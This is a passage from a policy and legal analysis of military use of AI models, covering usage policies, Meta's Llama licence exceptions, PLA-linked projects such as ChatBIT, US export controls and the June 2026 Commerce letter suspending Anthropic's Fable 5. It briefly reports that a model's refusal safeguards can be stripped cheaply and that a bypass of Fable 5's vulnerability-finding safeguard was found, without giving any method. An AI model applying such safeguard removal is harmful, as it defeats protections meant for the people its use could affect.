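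Google's reply and the reported terms could both be accurate. A ministry can have a duty to follow a usage policy while the vendor has no right to cut it off for breaking the policy. The vendor could complain, or perhaps sue for damages, but it would have to keep the service running in the meantime. Google's later agreement with the Pentagon leaves it in a similar position by denying it any veto over lawful operations. Microsoft's difficulty was finding the evidence, but under the reported Nimbus terms, even a vendor with complete evidence could be unable to cut off service.

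Israel had a practical reason to want such terms. In 2022 its Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, according to +972 Magazine. A government that keeps its tax or health records with a foreign company needs assurance that an unrelated dispute won't suddenly cut off its access. That need justifies a guarantee or a long notice period for essential civilian services, but it doesn't justify protecting an archive of intercepted calls in the same way.

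The Israeli army was already storing some of its internal data with Amazon before the Microsoft dispute. Public accounts do not establish whether Amazon also received Unit 8200's archive of calls, or whether Nimbus would cover it. If both are true, Microsoft's decision led the army to move the archive to a company that may have promised never to cut off its service.

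## Llama and other downloadable models in military hands

Microsoft could disable the Israeli unit's services because they ran on Microsoft's servers. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, can't do this because anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. The company doesn't see users' requests and has no account to suspend. Meta publishes its Llama models this way, so it can rely only on a licence to restrict their use.

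Armies find downloadable models attractive. Meta's Kaplan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* that governments can use Llama without passing sensitive data through an outside AI provider, train it further on their own secret data, and run it "on-device in the field". OpenAI's Pentagon agreement rules out this kind of edge deployment.

Refusal training offers little protection once a model's weights are public. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Users can also adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

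### The Llama licence and its exceptions

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to "facilitate, or assist in the planning or development of" activities that risk death or injury. Its examples start with military uses, warfare, nuclear industries, espionage and anything covered by ITAR, the American export rules for arms. Meta kept the clause for Llama 3. The Llama 4 version, reproduced in the licence catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, also bans removing safety measures.

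Meta's ban is one of the widest, and is broader than Anthropic's or OpenAI's weapons clause. It plausibly covers every step from (a) to (d) of the sample pipeline, because summarising field reports for a targeting staff assists in planning military action. Meta is also the least able to notice a breach.

In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US government agencies working on defence and national security, and for their contractors. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) lists 14 companies, including Palantir, Anduril and Lockheed Martin. Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Lockheed was using it to generate code. Scale AI was adapting it for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is close to step (c). Clegg asks countries to use AI ethically and in line with international law, but the announcement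 sets no specific limit on autonomous weapons or surveillance.

Meta soon extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. The Llama 4 policy, published between the two extensions, still contains the ban, so someone who reads only that policy would not learn that the armed forces of ten countries may use the model. In effect, Meta now restricts military use according to who the user is rather than what the model is used for, so Japan's army may build a planning tool that China's army may not.

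### ChatBIT

Shortly before Meta announced the first exception, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, had built a tool called ChatBIT on a Llama model. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, traced the tool to a paper by six researchers, some at the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's leading research body, and the others at two universities in Beijing.

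*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built for open-source intelligence, the analysis of published material. The researchers wanted such a model because existing ones produced too many invented facts. They collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to further train a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to improve its answers to military questions.

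ChatBIT's developers compared it with Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four standard measures, which count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer can score well on these measures and still get the crucial fact wrong. In *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, Cheung (2024) relays a more telling example, in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. These results show only that a model trained on military questions answered them somewhat better than one that wasn't.

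Two details in Reuters' coverage are misleading. Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4, but Cheung's account indicates that the figure was a claim about Vicuna. Reuters also called the base model Llama 2 and dated it to February 2023, but Meta released the first Llama that month and Llama 2 in July. The researchers specified only "LLaMA-13B" in their abstract. If they used the first version, a separate licence for non-commercial research applied.

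Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said that any PLA use was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that they had achieved much. The company also said that one "outdated" model mattered little beside China's huge spending on AI, according to PhoneArena's *Meta is letting the US military access its AI models*. Pineau was probably right that ChatBIT could do little harm, but her point offers no way to prevent similar models.

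The researchers did not say whether ChatBIT was in service, and they mentioned strategic planning and command decisions only as future uses. Reuters could not confirm what the model could do. Other papers described uses closer to combat, but in simulations. At AVIC, a state aircraft maker, researchers had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program made rapid adjustments. Cheung reports that this raised the system's score in one simulation by about 25–31%. Researchers at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises.

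Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, went further and judged it "very likely" that the PLA and China's defence industry had used Meta's models, among others, in intelligence tools. The public knows about ChatBIT because its makers published a paper, and Meta would have found no evidence if a military unit had kept its use of the models secret.

### DeepSeek and Qwen in Chinese military tenders

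The PLA no longer needs Llama. Most Chinese AI companies publish their weights, and by March 2026 other developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models (Luong 2026, *Two Loops*). *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau 2025) found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts.

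*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes individual requests. So does IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises records from the House report.

| Date | Model | What the military asked for | Source |
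|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | A model to run and adapt on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training range capable of "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek and Qwen | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, flight path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
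| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |

McFaul and Bresnick also found a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Another notice, which IANS describes, required four Chinese model families to work on an internal military network with no internet connection. On such a network, the developers would see no more of how their models were used than Meta saw with ChatBIT.

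A tender shows what a buyer wants, which may differ from what it gets. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 earlier requests, from 2023 and 2024, and could not tell whether they had led to working systems that the PLA adopted. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The House committees did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. Counting notices can overstate the number of projects. IANS describes a July notice for a cyber range with the same phrases as the March 2025 one, so both may concern one project. Counts also miss classified purchases, which never appear in these records.

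Some Chinese military researchers warned that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes produced unstable or risky tactical advice, such as "over-aggressive target assignments", according to Cheung and Lau. Still, the tenders are better evidence of military demand than ChatBIT was, because units offered to pay and companies won contracts.

The licences of these models may not prevent military use. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence with no limits on use, so an army can install R1 without breaking any of DeepSeek's rules.

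Keeping a model on the vendor's servers does not fully prevent this kind of use either. In distillation, developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers widely use the technique. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model to run inside military networks. OpenAI could in principle have seen those requests, but summarising code is as ordinary a task as step (a). OpenAI has no more control over the resulting model than Meta has over a downloaded Llama.

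### Who can enforce a licence

Llama's licence is an agreement between Meta and whoever accepts it. If the user breaks the terms, Meta can terminate the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Disputes go to the California courts. A civilian harmed by a Llama-based system could not normally sue under the licence, because that person is not a party to it. If Meta overlooks a breach or grants an exception, nobody else can use the licence to object.

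Meta could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show that the user had agreed to the terms, which is hard when the user got a renamed copy from somebody else. Meta could also claim that the user infringed its copyright by copying the weights without a valid licence. That claim does not depend on agreement, but it is uncertain whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process produces them.

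Either claim would be nearly useless against the PLA, which would probably plead state immunity and could ignore a Californian judgment. A contractor or cloud company with offices in the United States is much more vulnerable, because it has assets to lose and may have built a product that it would have to withdraw if Meta ended its licence.

### Why export rules exempt published models

The main US export regulations generally do not cover published technology and software. A licence requirement makes a seller get permission before supplying a particular buyer. A foreign army can download a publicly available file without dealing with a seller, so a licence requirement would mainly burden researchers and others who publish openly. Restricting publication would also raise free speech problems under the US Constitution.

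Export rules for downloadable models follow the precedent of encryption software. Meyer (2024), citing a Linux Foundation paper, explains that export restrictions can apply to open-source encryption unless it is "publicly available without restrictions on its further dissemination". Llama's licence restricts how people use the model but lets them pass it on under the same terms, so Llama probably counts as published. A developer with tighter control over who received its model would have a weaker claim to the exemption.

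The Commerce Department applied the same logic to AI in January 2025. Its rule controlled the weights of the most advanced models but exempted published weights. The department announced that May that it would withdraw the rule. China's draft export list of October 2026 also exempts technology that is already public.

The exemption does not cover hardware. The PLA laboratory that requested sixteen H100 chips could download DeepSeek and Qwen, but the chips to run them are under American export control. This gives governments some influence over the military use of open models, though that influence shrinks as Chinese chips improve.

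### Are the restrictions empty?

Cheung calls the licence's military restrictions "paper tigers" because Meta cannot enforce them against the PLA. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote more mildly that enforcement "remains a challenge" after release. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China out of the "cookie jar". They are right about the PLA, and there is no public sign that Meta's policy stopped any of these projects.

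The case for the restrictions depends on other users, such as large defence contractors, which have lawyers who read licences. Meta's exception would have been pointless if those companies had been willing to ignore the ban. Amazon and Microsoft host Llama for governments on their clouds and can close a customer's account, which Meta cannot do, although Klyman doubted that hosts would enforce developers' rules well. An allied defence ministry would also have good reason to avoid a supplier that could lose the right to its own software.

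But Meta has now exempted most of the users who were likely to obey. The ban still matters for companies that sell to armies outside the exempt countries. A European integrator that wanted to build the sample pipeline on Llama for an army in the Gulf would need Meta's permission, and its lawyers would probably insist on getting it. The integrator could also replace Llama with DeepSeek's R1, whose licence would not prohibit the work, in which case the ban would change which model the army used but would not prevent the targeting system.

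Clegg argued in 2024 that other countries were racing to build open models and that a global standard would emerge "whether the United States engages or not". The spread of Qwen and DeepSeek supports his prediction. It also makes Llama easier to replace, which weakens the case for Meta's ban.

Better labelling would help in some cases. The House committees want a standard that lets buyers identify the underlying model when a supplier sells it inside a product under another name, IANS reports. Their concern was Chinese models in American products. Airbnb, for example, told them that it runs customised Qwen models on US servers and has no agreement with any Chinese developer. Under the same standard, Meta or a customer could learn that an integrator's targeting software contains Llama, provided the integrator labels it honestly and someone outside the army is allowed to check.

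## American end-use controls, and their use against an AI model

Meta could neither inspect the Chinese military researchers who used Llama nor realistically punish them. A government has more power over what leaves its territory. American end-use controls require sellers to get a licence for some exports because of what the buyer will do with them, even if the product is ordinary. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of these controls against two of Anthropic's models.

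### How the rules treat an unlisted product

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main American rules for products with both civilian and military uses. BIS puts products it considers sensitive on the Commerce Control List. Most others are labeled "EAR99", which means the regulations apply to them but the list has no entry for them.

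The starting point favours the seller. Under BIS's *General Prohibitions*, a company may export without a licence unless the regulations specifically require one. Suppose an American company wants to sell a plain database program, which is on no control list, to an integrator abroad. It has four questions to answer:

1. Is the program subject to the EAR? American software usually is, although the regulations exempt published software and have separate tests for foreign products with American content.
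2. Who will receive it? BIS encourages exporters to check names against the government's Consolidated Screening List, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*. But the rules also restrict some buyers that appear on no list.
3. What will the buyer use it for?
4. What does the company know about the buyer and the use?

The company needs a licence if it knows that the program is going to a restricted user or use, even if the program looks harmless. Part 744 of the regulations sets out most of these users and uses.

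### Restricted uses and users

| Rule | Products covered | What triggers it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Everything subject to the EAR | Nuclear explosives, chemical and biological weapons, certain rockets and drones | Worldwide for chemical and biological weapons, with some exempt countries or uses for the rest |
| Military end use | Everything for Russia and Belarus, listed products for the others | Military equipment, armed forces and companies that support them | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua, Russia, Venezuela |
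| Military intelligence | Everything subject to the EAR | Intelligence units of the armed forces, and military equipment that supports them | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few others, such as Iran |
| Support by US persons | Any product, or none at all | Work that may help weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Broadly the same places as for those two rules |

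The rules on weapons of mass destruction in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) apply far back in the supply chain. A seller needs a licence if it knows that a buyer will use an item "directly or indirectly" in work on nuclear explosives, including research and work on components. For drones in certain countries, the rule normally applies to those with a range of at least 300 kilometres, but a seller that knows an item is for a drone there and cannot find out its range still needs a licence.

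BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers conventional weapons in its definition of military end use. The definition includes "incorporation into" an item on the US Munitions List or in certain military entries of the Commerce Control List, and any item that "supports or contributes to" the operation, maintenance, development or production of such equipment.

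This definition would cover much of the sample pipeline. If the targeting software is itself a military item, the definition covers the code from step (a) because the integrator incorporates it into that software. The ranked list at (d) contributes to operating the weapon at (f), and one could argue the same, though less easily, for the summaries at (b) and the plans at (c). The definition is broader than Anthropic's weapons clause and closer to Llama's ban on assisting in the planning of military activities.

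BIS has applied the same thinking to ordinary microprocessors, another general-purpose component. The examples of military use in its *Military End-Use Examples for Section 744.17* (2003) include putting microprocessors in targeting radar, command systems, and surveillance systems "suitable for supporting military operations". Like a model that drafts plans for the staff, a processor in a command system is not itself a weapon.

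The rule on military end users is in some ways broader, because it applies however the customer will use the product. Military end users include armed forces, national police and anyone "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses. An integrator that builds targeting software would qualify, so a seller could not avoid the rule by selling to the integrator instead of the army. BIS publishes a list of such users but warns that it is incomplete, and sellers have to judge unlisted customers themselves.

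For China, the military end-use rule applies only to products in BIS's *List of Items Subject to the Military End Use or End User*. A program outside that list could go to a Chinese army logistics office without a licence under this rule, but would need one to go to Russia.

BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on a product list. The rule names Russia's GRU and the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department, among others, and officials review licence applications with a presumption of denial.

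The last rule covers people and companies instead of products. A "US person" may not, without a licence, perform "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the restricted weapons programmes or intelligence users. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities* made clear that this applies even when the product is outside the EAR. An American engineer who adapts a Chinese model for the GRU would therefore need a licence, even if no American product is exported.

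The phrase "may assist or benefit" is very broad, but the rule applies to few users. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the rule to ordinary armed forces and military production. The regulations in force in April 2026 did not include that change.

### What the seller has to know

Nearly all of these rules depend on knowledge. BIS defines knowledge of a fact, such as a military use, to include "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards facts they know or deliberately avoids learning the facts.

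The definition therefore treats wilful blindness as knowledge. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog, sums up the test with the question, "What did you really think was happening?" It notes that American law on foreign bribery has applied the same standard since 1988 to companies that pay bribes through agents. Integrators pose a similar problem, since in both cases a company may prefer not to learn what its partner is doing.

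BIS explains how to apply the standard in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. A seller looks for red flags, signs that something about a sale is wrong. For example, the customer may be reluctant to discuss the end use, may turn down routine installation and training, or may be a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. If a red flag appears, the seller must investigate. If the concern remains, the seller should drop the sale or take the facts to BIS.

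Without a red flag, the seller generally has no duty to verify what the customer tells it. This limit is sensible, since few companies could investigate every buyer of a database program, but it protects sellers most when their component is most distant from the end use. The vendor of the coding assistant at (a) sees a programmer asking for ordinary code, and each company between the vendor and the end user can remove details that would have raised suspicion.

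Under the guidance, companies should not "self-blind", for example by having salespeople discourage customers from mentioning the end use. It is less clear whether a vendor self-blinds by agreeing not to see a customer's prompts. Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts on classified networks, but that arrangement was made for the customer's security and does not look like self-blinding. It would look more like self-blinding if a vendor had designed it to avoid learning about troubling uses.

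An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's. Under that principle, Microsoft's head office could not have claimed ignorance as a defense if staff in Israel understood what Unit 8200 was storing. The principle would not have made Microsoft's sale illegal, since neither the military rule nor the military-intelligence rule covers Israel. But it would be useful in a usage policy, because it gives managers a reason to make sure bad news reaches them.

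The export rules also create the opposite incentive to the one in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because they require an exporter that sees a red flag to ask about it. When Anthropic reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role in the Maduro raid, the Pentagon treated the question as a reason for distrust.

### Statements and inspections

A seller can ask the buyer for an end-use statement, a written declaration of what the product is for. BIS describes these statements as part of due diligence for certain chip-related work. A seller may rely on what a customer declares unless there are red flags, so an honest seller can be protected even if the customer lied convincingly. The statement still gives investigators a specific claim to test.

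American officials can also check the buyer before a shipment, or visit afterwards to see whether the product is where it should be. If they cannot verify a foreign company, BIS can put it on the Unverified List. Exporters must then meet extra conditions before selling to that company, including getting a signed statement from it for products that would otherwise need no licence.

Inspection visits suit equipment better than models. An inspector can count the servers in a data centre but cannot tell from the count what somebody trained on them. Evidence of how a hosted model was used would be in the vendor's records, if the vendor kept any. With a downloaded copy, there may be nothing in particular to inspect.

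### Chips used to train AI models

On 13 May 2025 BIS applied these rules to the computing power behind AI. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists three activities that may require a licence:

- Exporting advanced chips to a company such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train AI models for parties based in China, Macau or other countries in the same restricted group.
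- Transferring chips that are already abroad to a new user or a new use, knowing that they will serve such training.
- Providing support or any other service as a US person, knowing that it may assist such training.

In each case, the seller must also know that the resulting model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The statement covers long supply chains. For instance, a chip maker could sell to a cloud provider in Malaysia, which rents computing power to a Chinese developer, whose model goes to an intelligence unit. Few usage policies cover a component that many steps from its final use.

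The second activity matters because it can happen without the chips moving. A data centre operator could buy chips to serve a local bank and later rent them to another customer, and BIS treats that change as a new transaction. Most usage policies also forbid a new harmful use, but they rarely provide for a new review when the customer changes.

WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) argues that the guidance "confer[s] 'knowledge'" on exporters, who can no longer easily claim they were unaware of the danger. That probably overstates its legal effect, because BIS found only that access to the chips "has the potential" to enable the forbidden uses, which is much weaker than finding a high probability that a particular sale will do so. Companies still have reason to be cautious, since BIS threatened to put foreign firms on its Entity List, an export blacklist,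 even if they had broken no rule.

Separate guidance issued that day describes red flags for chip sales. One is a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its customers are headquartered outside China. WilmerHale also mentions a recommendation to check whether a data centre has the infrastructure for servers that need more than 10 megawatts. In effect, BIS expects a chip seller to ask about its customer's customers. A model vendor lacks that information when it sells through an integrator.

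The three activities all concern training, so they do not directly cover a military unit that runs a finished model. A unit that wants summaries or target lists may never train anything.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, its more capable model for cybersecurity. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a specified export now needs a licence. Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m., according to the company statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026).

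Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department had already used these letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to particular Chinese buyers. The letters are powerful because they replace the knowledge test. BIS needs to find only "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to" a restricted use, and from then on the company needs a licence, whatever it knows about its customers.

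Lutnick cited the military-intelligence rule and a 2018 law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report on the letter published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

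The immediate worry was hacking. The government told Anthropic there was a way around the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

The export licence requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including users in the United States.

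On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He lifted the requirement for both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search its models for security risks and deal with them, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious activity, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Because Anthropic can monitor its commercial service, the reporting promise gives the government some of the visibility it would otherwise lack.

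The fear of diversion was reasonable in principle, because an intelligence agency would value a model that can find unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported capabilities gave the finding a factual basis. The order's scope is harder to defend. The rule Lutnick cited covers a short list of countries, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that his letter did not say which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

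The best argument for a worldwide order is that the GRU is unlikely to open an account in its own name from Moscow and could instead use a front company in a friendly country. But it could also use a front company in Delaware, and the order would have missed that company if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

Members of Congress from both parties asked for the evidence. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four of them asked whether rival models had the same capability and whether the department had skipped the consultation that the 2018 law requires. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He said the letter was based on an evaluation of the model's risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

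Kessler also said that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for new models. The government had considerably expanded the use of controls meant to keep products from particular foreign users, and they now influenced when an American company may release a model to anyone.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

If Anthropic sent Claude's weights to a server in another country, that would be an export in the ordinary sense, because a file would leave the United States. A foreign user who types a question receives only an answer, while the weights and source code stay where they are.

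The regulations also cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national there. Lutnick's letter also relied on this idea when it covered "release of the model" to foreigners. But as Harvard Law Review points out, BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on BIS's website in June 2026.

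The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS authority over remote access. The bill is modest evidence that BIS lacks that authority now, although legislators sometimes propose a law just to remove doubt.

The government's strongest reply would be to point to distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. Chinese military researchers have already done this with an OpenAI model's answers. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, the distinction between giving access to a model and releasing it begins to look artificial.

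Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. The comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country can still be an export. Even so, one user's questions about a spreadsheet do not transfer a model, and the letter covered that user as well as a laboratory sending millions of prompts.

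Under another theory, which the essay credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a model's answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Instructions for a missile part could qualify, while a summary of field reports at (b) almost certainly would not. This approach would put the restriction closer to the harm, but Lutnick's letter named the models and did not specify any kind of answer.

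Under the existing rules, answering a prompt is probably not an export in most cases. BIS may be better able to act under its rule on US persons, which covers services and does not require an export. If Anthropic knowingly sold access to the GRU, it would be performing a service for a military-intelligence user. BIS can also send is-informed letters under this rule, though a ban on serving all foreigners would be hard to connect to military intelligence.

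Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, which removed much of the pressure for a court to settle the question.

### China's draft list

China's proposal of October 2026 distinguishes deployment from access more clearly than the American letter did. The draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to install such a model in a foreign data centre, but not to serve foreign customers from servers in China.

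The draft adds 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of agents designed for national defence and of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. Chan (2026) writes in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that models could need a licence if they have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max already have more than 2 trillion parameters.

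This approach is mostly item-based. A parameter count is much easier to check than a buyer's intentions, but it is a poor guide to military use because a small model can summarise field reports well. The exception for remote access would also let a foreign army use a restricted Chinese model for steps (a) to (d) without this counting as an export under the draft.

The Chinese line is still clearer for companies than the American one, because companies know where their servers are but often do not know who their users are. It also protects their foreign sales. Exporters had to register certain transfers from 16 October, pending the final rules, and the public consultation was due to close on 15 November.

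### Government powers and domestic use

A vendor that discovers a breach of its usage policy can close the account or sue. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US government can refuse a licence in advance, inspect the buyer, and seek fines or prison sentences after a violation. It can also cut a company off from American exports, which would hurt most integrators far more than losing access to one model.

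The American controls also impose a stronger duty to stop, since anyone who knows of a violation may not go on selling, financing or servicing the product concerned. By contrast, Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel in Project Nimbus that they would not suspend service even if a customer broke their terms. A usage policy with a duty to stop would conflict with such a promise, so the vendor would have to choose between them before signing.

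Officials do not necessarily use these powers well. As of July 2026, BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures reported by S&P Global. The government also does not publish is-informed letters, so the public learned the details of Anthropic's only because the press obtained a copy. Private exceptions to usage policies are similarly difficult for the public to learn about.

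The largest gap in these controls is domestic use. If an American integrator sells the sample pipeline to the US Army, there is no export to license, and Part 744 does not restrict the model's part in it. Claude's work in Maven raised no question under these rules. The outcome would be very different if the customer were Russian, because the rules depend on whose army it is and hardly at all on whether an officer checks the targets.

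## When a part makes the whole product controlled: content thresholds and F-35 parts

Unlike end-use controls, which depend on what a seller knows about the buyer, other American export rules depend on what a product contains or how it was made. They can therefore apply to a foreign company's product even when nobody suspects the buyer of anything. These rules work well for parts that someone can inspect or price, but they mostly don't cover general language models. A Dutch dispute over spare parts for F-35 fighter jets raises a further problem, because the parts are plainly military but pass through a stock that many countries share.

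### A share of the value

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product with American parts usually falls under the Export Administration Regulations only if its controlled American content exceeds a threshold percentage of the product's value. According to BIS's *Part 734*, the exporter calculates this percentage by dividing the market value of the controlled content by the market value of the finished product.

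Suppose a German company puts $30,000 of controlled American electronics into a console that it sells for $200,000. The controlled electronics make up 30,000 ÷ 200,000, or 15%, of the console's price.

| Threshold | Where it applies | Result for the console |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Most products going to most countries | Outside the regulations |
| 10% | Most products going to a few embargoed countries, such as Iran | Subject to the regulations |
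| 0% | Particular combinations, such as certain American military parts in a product going to a country under a US arms embargo | Subject to the regulations if it contains such a part |

A product that is subject to the regulations does not always need a licence, but the exporter has to check. The result can also change with the price. If the company could sell the same console for 300,000 dollars, the share would be exactly 10%, and the console would fall within the stricter threshold too. Exporters calculate the share themselves, but BIS requires them to use fair market prices, so a company cannot lower the share by buying parts cheaply from its own subsidiary.

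American content counts as controlled only if exporting it by itself to the finished product's destination would require a licence. The exporter must ignore Part 744, which contains the end-use controls, so a component that needs a licence only because the buyer is an army adds nothing to the total. A general model that is on no control list would usually count as zero, whatever the integrator paid for it.

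Even a listed model would count only if it were "incorporated" in the product. BIS uses that word for content that is essential to the product's functioning, customarily sold with it and re-exported with it. A copy of a model installed on an army's own servers could meet all three conditions. A hosted summariser at step (b) of the sample pipeline would not meet the third, because the model never leaves the vendor's data centre. The coding assistant at (a) is not re-exported with the product either, and BIS excludes even source code and technology that a company uses only to design or produce the product.

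A component's share of a system's value is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a foreign integrator sells a targeting system for 20 million dollars. It contains 6 million dollars' worth of American cameras that need an export licence, and a copy of an American language model that cost 20,000 dollars. The cameras make up 30% of the value, which is enough to bring the whole system under American control. The model would make up only 0.1%, even if BIS had listed it. Yet the army using the system might find equivalent cameras elsewhere, while the model's summaries influence which buildings its officers consider. Competition among AI vendors would lower the model's price, and therefore its share, without changing what it does.

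The rules for software can shrink the share even more. When valuing a foreign program, the exporter may add estimated future sales to the orders it already has. If an integrator pays a flat $30,000 for an American component and expects the program's sales to total $3 million, the component's share is 1%.

BIS does not apply the value test to some products in which a cheap part matters a great deal. For certain chipmaking machines going to China, one controlled American integrated circuit can bring the whole machine under US export controls. BIS could set a zero threshold for language models too, but it would first have to decide which models to list, and the importance of a general model ranges from trivial to decisive depending on the product.

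### Military parts with no threshold

The State Department administers separate rules for arms, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under *Subpart B—General Policies and Processes* in the eCFR, the online version of US federal regulations, items on the US Munitions List "remain subject to this subchapter following incorporation or integration into any item" outside the list, unless the regulations provide otherwise. Lawyers call this the see-through rule because officials look through the finished product to the part inside.

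If the German console contained one munitions-list sensor worth 500 dollars, a quarter of one percent of the console's value, the company would still generally need the State Department's approval to send the console on to another country. The department also checks how buyers use American arms exports, through a programme called Blue Lantern, and an exporter can lose its licence after an unfavourable check.

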